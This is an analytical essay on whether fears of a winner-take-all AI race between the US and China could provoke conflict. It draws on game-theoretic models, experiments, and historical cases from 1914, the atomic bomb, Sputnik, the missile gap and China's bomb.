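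Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also let both states choose whether to race or pause. They put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if a state races. In a much simplified version of their game, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 minus 15% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Racing is then better than pausing only if that harm is less than about 2.3 times the value of winning safely. If the harm is greater, a state prefers to pause as long as its rival does.

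But if the rival races, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out, as it does for Tan, and the state races too. It is then stable for both to pause or for both to race, and each state does whatever it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". In some cases in their full model, a state pauses whatever its rival does, because a catastrophe would be bad enough or its lead is comfortable enough.

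A leader who believes the prize is smaller needs less fear of catastrophe to hold back. If the loser got half as much as the winner, a state would prefer a mutual pause even when the harm from a catastrophe was only two thirds as large as the benefit of victory. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model.

They think this fear is growing, and cite polls and open letters by researchers. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is much better evidence about researchers and the public than about presidents. Trump said in September 2026 that the pace of AI did not worry him. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

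Neither model includes the option of attacking a rival's project. If a state could attack, ruin would no longer cancel out of the calculation, because destroying the rival's data centre would make ruin less likely. A government that fears uncontrolled AI would add the harm it fears to L, the amount it stands to lose if the rival succeeds. It might then develop its own AI more carefully but be more willing to attack its rival's project.

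### Evidence from experiments and crisis games

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem with money in a laboratory. Students played in anonymous pairs. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth one dollar. If player B refused, each player paid 20 cents and the computer held a lottery for the whole resource, including its value in all later rounds. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% from the second round onwards. B therefore had to choose between fighting early, while still strong, and accepting an offer and bargaining from a weaker position later.

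In Tingley's experiment, 36 students played the game with a 30% chance that it would continue after each round, and another 36 played with a 70% chance. In theory, B should accept a reasonable first offer when the game will probably end soon, and refuse any first offer when it will probably go on.

| First-round offers, after players had gained experience | Refused when the chance of continuing was 30% | Refused when it was 70% |
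|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least half | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 70% | 35% | 61% |

The students' choices shifted in the direction the theory predicts. The last row is the most striking, because these players turned down most of the money on offer to avoid a weak position later. But the difference for all offers together fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and there was almost no difference the first time the students went through the experiment. The theory also predicted the exact rates of fighting poorly. Many players fought when it predicted a deal, and many did the reverse.

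In Tingley's experiment, a longer future made conflict more likely. Political scientists usually expect the opposite, since people who will meet again have a reason to cooperate. But when power is about to shift, a longer future gives the declining side more time as the weaker one. In Fearon's formula for preventive war, which Tingley used to design the experiment, a 95% chance that the game continues would make B fight even if A's chance of winning were going to rise only from 30% to 32%. This is partly because fighting costs only 20 cents, which is trivial for a prize that lasts so long, whereas the harm from a war between nuclear powers would hardly be trivial. Still, the result suggests that claiming the winner's lead in AI will last for ever may be more dangerous than claiming it will be large.

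The students were not politicians, they were playing for about $20, and Tingley told them the odds. They did not have to guess the size of the prize or what the other player believed about it, the two things leaders would find hardest to judge in an AI crisis.

Crisis games come closer to those conditions but offer less control. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It describes races as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but the agreements came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also used about 25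 tabletop exercises to prepare its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

These games can reveal moves that planners had overlooked. They are poor evidence of how likely an attack is, because the organisers haven't compared players who believe in a total prize with otherwise similar players who don't. Designers of games about transformative AI also more or less choose L for the players, and the players don't risk death if the other team retaliates.

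### Would it be rational to attack?

In the simple model, a large enough L always leads to an attack if C stays fixed. Against a nuclear power, C wouldn't stay fixed. Suppose that an attack leads to nuclear war with probability n, that waiting carries no such risk, and that the state thinks nuclear war would be as bad as losing the AI race. With the earlier numbers, the benefit of attacking is 0.15 × L, and C becomes 10 + n × L. If n is 5%, the state attacks when L exceeds 100. If n is 15% or more, it never attacks, however large L is.

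Even a leader who believes that the winner takes all has good reason not to attack a nuclear power, unless he thinks that defeat would be much worse than nuclear war or that retaliation is very unlikely. People differ on whether defeat or nuclear war would be worse. Baliga and Sjöström quote Bertrand Russell's Cold War view that communist domination would be "the lesser of two evils" if the only alternative was human extinction. Tingley quotes Bismarck's comparison of preventive war to suicide for fear of death.

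In a chapter for Perry World House's collection, Fearon doubts that even AGI would enable a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or to build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, nuclear weapons discourage attack in two ways. They raise C for the attacker, and they lower L for the loser, who could still prevent an invasion.

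As Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, though, this can calm governments only if they believe it. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to become useless may feel an "imperative to strike first". China, with its smaller arsenal, would have more reason to worry about this than the United States.

Nuclear weapons are also much better at deterring bombing than sabotage, because the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre, a bribed engineer or an unexplained fire may not know whom to punish. Suppose sabotage works only one time in five but leaves the attacker just 2 worse off. With q still at 0.3, it becomes worthwhile once L exceeds about 33, half the threshold for the open attack. Some analysts want states to deter one another's AGI projects by threatening sabotage.

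A government with only a moderate belief in the prize might therefore sabotage a rival that it would never bomb. If the victim found its systems damaged in the middle of a crisis, it would have to decide whether the saboteur had finished or was preparing for something worse, and its estimate of r in the model would rise.

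## What happened when leaders misjudged the prize in earlier rivalries?

In July 1914 Germany's leaders could go to war or wait while Russia grew stronger, much like the state in the simple model of preventive attack. They had to guess how strong Russia would become and how a war would go, and historians have had more than a century to check those guesses. Historians can check four American cases between 1939 and 1964 in a similar way, because leaders also had to decide what to spend or risk before they knew what a rival had or what winning would bring.

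### July 1914

Most European armies before the First World War thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that nearly the reverse was true, because machine guns, barbed wire and railways all helped the defender. The French general Ferdinand Foch, for example, imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000, with each man firing once a minute, giving the attackers an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone fired ten times as fast, the advantage would grow to 10,000, so Foch concluded that better guns favour the attack. He did not account for the protection defenders get from a trench while attackers cross open ground.

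German leaders also feared Russia, which planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, wrote on 18 July 1914 that in a few years Russia would "crush us by the number of her soldiers". He later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him in May that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it could still win. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

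Van Evera's main point is that the two beliefs depended on each other. A bigger Russian army was a mortal danger only if a bigger army could easily conquer Germany. The belief that attackers had the advantage therefore made waiting look more dangerous and war look more likely to succeed. It also made short delays in mobilising seem serious. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera calculates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilising secretly before its rival. He considers the war partly preventive, but pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

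In the same issue of the journal, Jack Snyder asked why armies believed in attacking despite the evidence from recent wars. He argued that this belief suited general staffs as organisations, because an offensive plan justifies a large professional army and leaves civilians little say once war begins.

Many German officers expected the attack through Belgium to defeat France in a few weeks. It failed, and the war lasted more than four years and killed about nine million soldiers. Bethmann had remarked in June 1914 that a world war might destroy some thrones, and the German emperor lost his as a result of the war.

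Some German officials privately doubted the danger they described in public. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, Jagow's predecessor at the foreign office, admitted in 1910 that if Germany did not conjure up a war, nobody else would. But many voters believed the public version, and Bethmann complained that nationalists were making a reasonable foreign policy impossible. An admiral later blamed the government's belligerence in July 1914 partly on this pressure. Leaders who exaggerate the stakes may therefore lose the freedom to act on what they really believe.

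In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Keir Lieber rejects much of this account. He writes that newer evidence suggests German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, and started it anyway to dominate Europe. Moltke's well-known memorandum to Bethmann of 29 July supports him on the first point, since it predicted that the war would ruin European civilisation for decades. Van Evera quotes the same memorandum's warning that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

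If Lieber is right, leaders did not start World War I because they underestimated how destructive the war would be. That makes the perceived stakes more important, because leaders who expect a catastrophe and still go to war must think a great deal depends on winning. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

Other historians disagree about whether Germany was unusual. In the debate *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. Dale Copeland replies that the French and Russians mobilised because they correctly expected a German attack within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a small one against Serbia. Stephen Schuker adds that Berlin had no intelligence that Russia would turn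 hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks Germany did have something to worry about.

Trachtenberg also went back to the documents behind the most famous case against Germany, made by the historian Fritz Fischer in the 1960s. Fischer had cited a memorandum of December 1912 to show that Bethmann wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. But in the memorandum, Bethmann tells the army and navy that he will tolerate no press agitation for their plans. If a historian with access to the archive can misread a leader this badly, so can a foreign ministry working from speeches.

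Historians may never reach a settled verdict. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) describes each consensus as "fragile and short-lived". All three historians in the 2017 debate accept that German leaders thought in terms of preventive war, but they disagree on whether the fear behind it was reasonable and on how much blame Germany deserves for acting on it.

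### The German atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler soon realised what a German bomb would mean. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warning that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. When the financier Alexander Sachs brought him the letter that October, Roosevelt said the purpose was to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up".

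Roosevelt did not at first treat the atomic bomb as a race. The US government's uranium committee began with $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion, came after British scientists calculated in 1940 and 1941 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235.

By then the Germans were giving up on a bomb. In early 1942 their army decided that one would not be ready in time to affect the war and handed most of the research to civilians. Werner Heisenberg's last experimental reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch, never sustained a chain reaction. The Americans learned in November 1944 how little Germany had achieved, when an intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

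Roosevelt and his advisers were right about the atomic bomb but overestimated Germany's progress towards building one. Their fear was still reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists, had started early and kept its work secret. Someone who favours racing for AGI could fairly say that America was right to take the threat seriously, because the same policy would have been essential if Germany had been close to a bomb.

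The atomic bomb programme continued after the threat of a German bomb had passed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, when he heard that the Germans had no serious bomb project, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. By the time Rotblat left, there were other reasons to continue. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that about two weeks after taking charge he already thought of Russia as the enemy.

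Historians largely agree that fear of Germany started the American atomic bomb programme, but they disagree about why America used the bomb. Gar Alperovitz has argued that the main purpose was to intimidate the Soviet Union. Many others think that Truman mostly wanted to end the war and that few people in Washington seriously considered not using a weapon that had cost so much.

### "Control of space means control of the world"

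The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Intercept, in a critique of people who compare AI to Sputnik, quotes a description of the satellite as "barely more than a radio transmitter with batteries". But the rocket that carried it could also carry a hydrogen bomb to America.

On 7 January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that "control of space means control of the world". He said this control would be more complete than any achieved by weapons or occupying troops, and that whoever held it could cause droughts and floods, raise sea levels and divert the Gulf Stream. He called it "the ultimate position" and wanted America to win and hold it.

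Apart from the reference to the Gulf Stream, Johnson's words could be about AI. He claimed that the prize was total and only one side could have it, and implied that the winner would keep it. Putin made the same kind of claim about AI in 2017. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to it when he told an interviewer, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

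Johnson had another reason to be alarmed in public. Soon after Sputnik, his aide George Reedy had told him that the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. But Johnson may well have believed what he said, since he spent weeks that winter questioning generals and scientists at Senate hearings. President Eisenhower, who had better intelligence, said Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

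Johnson helped create NASA in 1958 and, as vice president in 1961, recommended that America try to reach the Moon first. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. President Kennedy's reasons were narrower than Johnson's speech suggests. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told the head of NASA that beating the Russians to the Moon was what justified the money, because "I'm not that interested in space".

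Later events tested the claim about as fairly as history allows. The Soviet Union led for several years, launching the first satellite and putting the first man in orbit, and the United States landed men on the Moon in 1969. Neither country gained control of the other or of anything else on Earth as a result, and nobody has learned to divert the Gulf Stream.

Space did turn out to be valuable. Armies now depend on satellites to navigate, communicate and find targets, and the Moon landing brought America a great deal of prestige. But both superpowers had spy satellites by 1962, and each could keep using its own regardless of what the other did. By 1967 Johnson, who had become president, had stopped trying to win the ultimate position and settled for an agreement that nobody would have it. The treaty he signed that year bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any country to claim the Moon.

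Historians generally agree that the shock of Sputnik led to NASA and that rivalry with Moscow led to Apollo. As motives, they give much more weight to prestige and party politics than to any belief that a country could rule the Earth from orbit. The winner-take-all claim in Johnson's speech helped raise money, but there is little evidence that the people who spent it took the claim literally.

Johnson thought the space programme had been worth the money because satellites had revealed how many missiles the Soviets had, a benefit he had not foreseen in 1958. He told an audience in Nashville in March 1967 that the satellite photographs alone were worth ten times what the programme had cost. He said that earlier guesses had been "way off" and that Americans had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor".

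### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. Estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have in 1961 varied enormously.

| Whose estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
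| CIA, 1960 | About 150 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number ready for use | About 4 |

Even the lowest estimate of 1960 was more than ten times too high. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for new missiles, gave the highest official figure, and the services that competed with it for funds gave the lowest. This could have happened without anyone lying, because the analysts had very little evidence about Soviet bases, and thin evidence leaves more room for an organisation's interests to influence its judgement.

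The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Seeming strong can give a weak country some protection, but the bluff also helped American politicians who wanted more missiles. When Washington exposed the bluff in October 1961, Khrushchev was behind a rival that was building faster than ever. The following year he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked, although historians disagree about how much this mattered to him compared with defending Cuba.

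Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that it did not exist, and the White House hurriedly played down the remark. By autumn 1961 satellite photographs had confirmed that there was no gap. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines.

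The reporter David Halberstam describes a meeting in which Kennedy's advisers argued that 450 of the new Minuteman missiles would protect the country as well as the 950 McNamara was asking for. McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, McNamara replied that it was "the smallest number we can take up on the Hill without getting murdered". The final number was 1,000.

McNamara said in 1967 that America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. Few historians now dispute that the missile gap was imaginary. It is harder to say how much of the build-up the belief in it caused, because the Air Force, Congress and the missile companies all had other reasons to want more missiles. It is also unclear how much Kennedy believed his campaign speeches, since he had received intelligence briefings before the election.

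### China's bomb

By 1963 American intelligence knew that China was working on a nuclear weapon. Kennedy said in August that a nuclear China might create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. He was thinking of China's 700 million people, its weaker neighbours, and its leaders, who talked about nuclear war with alarming calm.

Kennedy considered using force to stop China from building nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also considered air strikes, a blockade and sabotage by commandos from Taiwan.

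Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, studied what a Chinese bomb would change, and in April 1964 he examined the case for attacking China's nuclear sites. He concluded that the bomb would not change enough to justify the risks of an attack. China could not use a few bombs without inviting its own destruction, so it would probably remain cautious. An attack might miss important sites, and China could rebuild what it lost within a few years. Other countries would also blame America for an unprovoked war.

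In the model's terms, Robert Johnson lowered the estimates of the loss and of the chance that an attack would work, and raised the estimate of an attack's drawbacks. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and he accepted their view. They kept open the option of attacking if a war began for other reasons. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

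The test showed that one of the doubts was justified. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant the Americans did not think was ready. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production could have started a war without stopping the test.

The danger proved much smaller than Kennedy had feared. China promised on the day of the test never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a few hundred warheads at most. It did not overrun its neighbours. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, less than eight years after Washington had discussed bombing Chinese laboratories. (The bomb did have serious effects. It gave India, for example, a strong reason to want one of its own.)

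Historians disagree about how close the United States came to an attack. Gordon Chang found evidence in the 1980s that Kennedy had seriously pursued joint action with Moscow, while some of Kennedy's former advisers said it had never gone beyond talk. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later studied many more declassified documents and concluded that Kennedy had been serious. He died eleven months before the test, and nobody knows what he would have done in September 1964. President Johnson was campaigning that autumn as the candidate less likely to start a war, so the study may only have given him good arguments for what he already preferred.

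### What the cases have in common

Leaders exaggerated the prize in only some of these episodes, although people often describe the episodes that way. The leaders made different mistakes and discovered them at different times.

| Case | What leaders misjudged | When better information came | Did it change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | The ease of winning, though Lieber disagrees | After the war began | Too late |
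| German atomic bomb | The rival's progress | November 1944 | No |
| Control of space | The nature of the prize | Gradually, in the 1960s | Somewhat: NASA's budget fell after 1966 |
| Missile gap | The number of Soviet missiles | 1961 | Very little |
| China's bomb | How much a Chinese bomb would change | Before the test | Probably, since it supported restraint |

Better information helped most when the government had not yet committed itself to a programme. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and by late 1961 generals, factories and members of Congress depended on the missile programme. New purposes easily replaced the original ones. This suggests that if America or China started a crash AGI programme because of a false belief about the other, it would probably not cancel the programme after learning the truth.

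China's case also shows that a leader can think the danger is very great and still not attack. American officials had time to study the question, alternatives to force, and a clear view of what might go wrong. It also helped that someone asked what China could do with the weapon once it had it. Officials who say that whoever wins AI wins have rarely explained in public what a rival could do with AI if it won.

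But restraint was easier for the United States in 1964 than it would be for a country that thought it was losing a race to superintelligence. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons when China was about to get its first. Waiting was unpleasant, but nobody in Washington thought it would lead to permanent Chinese rule. Germany's leaders in 1914 thought their country would soon be permanently weaker than its rivals, and a government that believed a rival could gain a decisive lead in AI would have the same fear.

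Ferguson thinks Beijing may be in that position now. He compares America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, an analogy he admits is imperfect, and argues that Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack if he waits. In Ferguson's view, Xi's most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Xi might not need to invade, because he could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

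A war could plausibly start this way, but Ferguson infers Xi's fears from America's lead and from public Chinese statements about security. Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips in 2026 looks more like preparation for a long competition. It is also mildly reassuring that Stalin did not attack America during the four years Ferguson chose for comparison.

### How far the comparison goes

Five cases cannot show how often a false belief about the stakes leads to disaster. Historians write many more books about July 1914 than about crises that frightened officials but came to nothing, so a list of famous cases will include too many disasters. A list of false alarms is also biased, because it leaves out leaders who made the opposite mistake and underestimated a threat. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German attack in 1941, and his country nearly collapsed.

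Theory doesn't offer an independent check on the 1914 case because political scientists developed much of their thinking about pre-emption and the security dilemma with that war in mind. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, point out that this makes it a problem to test the same theories against the war. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War*, goes further and argues that recent historical work seriously challenges most of the main theories applied to the war, including deterrence and rational decision-making. He stresses that leaders exaggerate their own constraints and their opponents' freedom to act.

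AI is also harder to count than missiles. In 1961 a satellite could photograph launch sites, and an analyst who saw four of them could roughly judge the threat they posed. Satellites can photograph data centres too, and governments can estimate how many chips a country has. But two countries with the same number of chips may have very different models, and a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. Satellite photographs ended the argument about the missile gap within months, but it is hard to think of a photograph that would do the same if American officials came to believe wrongly in an AI gap.

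## Does the talk bring about the race it describes, and can leaders reverse it?

When many Americans believed in a missile gap, the Soviet Union had about four long-range missiles ready for use. By 1972 it had about 1,500, compared with America's 1,054. Soviet leaders built them for several reasons, including the large American force that fear of the gap had helped to justify. Someone who had warned of a gap in 1958 could have taken the 1972 figures as proof that he had been right.

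Critics of talk about an AI race often call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton used the term strictly, to mean a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. One of his examples was trade unions that excluded black workers for supposedly being strikebreakers. Some of the excluded men, who had few other jobs to choose from, then took work breaking strikes. He also described diplomats who think war is inevitable, treat each of the other side's precautions as a threat, and help bring on the war by responding with their own.

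Merton warned that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the beginning. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, examines when these prophecies are most likely to arise, and stresses that the people involved don't realise their own belief helped produce the result.

For AI, the critics propose a chain of five steps:

1. Somebody persuades officials that the winner will take all and that the rival is already racing.
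2. The officials spend more on AI, restrict exports and keep more secrets.
3. The rival's leaders see this as hostile.
4. They respond in kind.
5. Officials in the first country point to the response as proof that there was a race.

Merton's conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy can fail in two ways. If China has secretly been racing for superintelligence all along, American fears were true from the start and so were not self-fulfilling. If China would have begun racing in 2028 whatever Washington did, those fears came before the race but did not cause it.

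The first step also contains two beliefs, that AI could disarm a nuclear power and that China is racing. Only the second can easily come true because people act on it. If America acts as though China is racing, China may well start. Two countries could race hard without making AI able to disarm a nuclear power, although they might make a lead somewhat more valuable by relying on AI for more of their defences.

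### The argument and its authors

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated November 2017, two months after Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. They worried that both talk of a race and an actual race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety, and they asked how else researchers might describe AI to encourage cooperation. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead in AI.

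Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the think tank CNAS, went further in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. According to CNAS's summary (2019), a widespread belief in a race is more dangerous to a country than falling behind, because it could lead every country to rush unsafe AI into use. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he objected to the term "arms race" itself. Countries in an arms race raise military spending well above normal levels to outdo each other, but military spending on AI was a tiny part of defence budgets. AI is also a general technology with mostly civilian uses, so it makes little sense to count it like battleships.

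Scharre's objection has held up fairly well for military spending. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems in 2026 was less than 2% of its budget. But his definition of an arms race is based on defence budgets, so it leaves out nearly all of the enormous sums that private companies were spending on AI by 2026. He also thought that military competition could be dangerous without being an arms race, because commanders who fear falling behind may skimp on testing.

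In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is a fiction. A Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote repeats his warning that this fiction could be self-fulfilling. But Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. This makes his warning more alarming, because a false belief that a rival is racing is most dangerous when the prize might be real.

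Rendall and colleagues made the argument again in October 2026. They think that so far only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that Beijing may feel compelled to join in if the story takes hold. They add that AI still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions. This is decent evidence that neither government is racing as fast as it can. It also slightly weakens their argument, because nine years of talk have not yet produced the race they fear.

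### Would the rivalry exist without the words?

Many people think that the rivalry has material causes and that the talk merely describes it. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote but disagree with, places AI at the forefront of a "Thucydidean rivalry". The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. On this view, China's growth would have alarmed Washington even without machine learning, and two great powers would naturally compete over a technology that finds targets, breaks into computers and might speed up the whole economy.

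Money is another material cause of the race. Even if politicians had said nothing about AI since 2017, OpenAI and Google would be competing for customers, and Chinese companies would be trying to catch up with both.

The critics can accept all of this, because they claim only that talk makes an otherwise manageable competition more hurried, secretive and hostile. That is harder to test than the claim that talk created the rivalry. But if they are right, officials should have changed what they did after hearing the winner-take-all claims, and their rivals should have reacted.

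### Three sequences

The most famous claim, Putin's, seems to have had the least effect. Americans quoted it widely after his lesson, including in a 2018 Congressional Research Service briefing. But the Pentagon had been planning to use AI since at least 2014, and in April 2017, more than four months before Putin spoke, it set up Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI then grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the officials and contractors who wanted more money mostly warned about China. They could quote Putin in support of something they already believed. The later steps toward a race didn't happen either, because Russia never spent on AI as if it were racing anyone.

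A second sequence began in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game invented in China and still closely followed there. By one widely repeated count, 280 million people in China watched. That October, the Obama White House published two reports on AI, one with a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of articles mentioning deep learning. AlphaGo beat China's own Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later the State Council published its plan to make China the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

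Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. The American reports probably mattered too, since the Chinese plan covers many of the same topics. But nobody in the Obama administration had said that the winner of AI would rule the world, and Putin did not say it until six weeks after China's plan came out. Beijing was reacting to a demonstration of what AI could do and to a foreign government's serious interest in it.

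Washington then took China's reaction as a challenge. Transformer identifies this plan as the source of American fears of losing an AI race to China. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. So most of the chain is present, but it started with impressive engineering and a sensible policy report. This looks more like a security dilemma than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it could start without anyone believing anything false.

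American export controls are the best case for the critics. Before the Biden administration restricted advanced chips in October 2022, some of the officials involved had already come to think that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to get it would keep its lead. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the controls to a small group who had worked together at a Georgetown research centre and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. These people were not repeating a slogan, but a belief about the prize was probably one reason for the policy. (Others were China's military modernisation and its use of AI for surveillance.)

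Chinese leaders saw the controls as hostile. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in 2024 it set up the largest of its national chip funds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. When DeepSeek released its R1 model anyway in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. His response closely resembles Merton's account of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof that he was right.

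But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its first national chip fund dates from 2014, and its Made in China 2025 programme set targets for domestic components a year later. In 2018 an American ban on selling parts to the Chinese company ZTE almost destroyed the company, and in 2019 Washington restricted Huawei. The third chip fund is slightly larger than the first two combined. This history suggests that the controls strengthened an existing policy but did not create it. They probably had more effect on Chinese companies, which had happily bought Nvidia's chips until they could no longer count on getting them.

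| Step | Putin's line, 2017 | AlphaGo and China's plan, 2016–2017 | Export controls, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim persuades officials | Hardly, the Pentagon had already started | No, a machine's victory persuaded them | Partly |
| Money, restrictions or secrecy follow | Yes, but mainly because of China | Yes, in Beijing | Yes, in Washington |
| The rival sees this as hostile | Little sign of it | Yes, many Americans did | Yes |
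| The rival responds | Hardly | Yes | Yes, mainly by making chips |
| The response seems to prove the claim | No | Yes | Yes |

China also responded to the controls by racing to build chip factories, rather than making the dash for AGI that American officials had feared. This may still lead to a push for AGI eventually, since a country with plenty of its own chips could attempt it at any time. But Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

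### How to tell words from other causes

Chinese archives would help a great deal in judging whether American talk influenced China. If officials arguing for self-reliance in 2023 cited American speeches about dominance, the talk mattered, and if they cited only the list of banned chips, it probably didn't. Outsiders won't read those documents for decades, and until then the most useful evidence comes from times when American words and actions didn't match.

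Since returning to office, Trump has spoken of winning far more than Biden did, but he has allowed China to buy better chips than Biden would. If China mainly reacted to deeds, it should have welcomed the chips and eased its push for self-reliance. Instead it has rejected most of them. The critics could say that Trump's words undid the effect of his concessions. Someone who favours material causes could answer that China had decided by 2022 at the latest never to depend on American chips again, and that no American president's statements or chip sales will change that.

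One episode supports the critics. In July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chips. The permission to sell had not changed. Chinese officials had other motives, including suspicions about hidden controls in the chips and a wish to help domestic suppliers, so the remark may have given them an excuse. Even so, this is the clearest case of an American official's words alone affecting China's actions on AI.

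In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but Congress did not start one. China does not appear to have responded to this alarming proposal with a crash programme of its own. This is mildly reassuring, although Beijing may simply know how little power the commission has.

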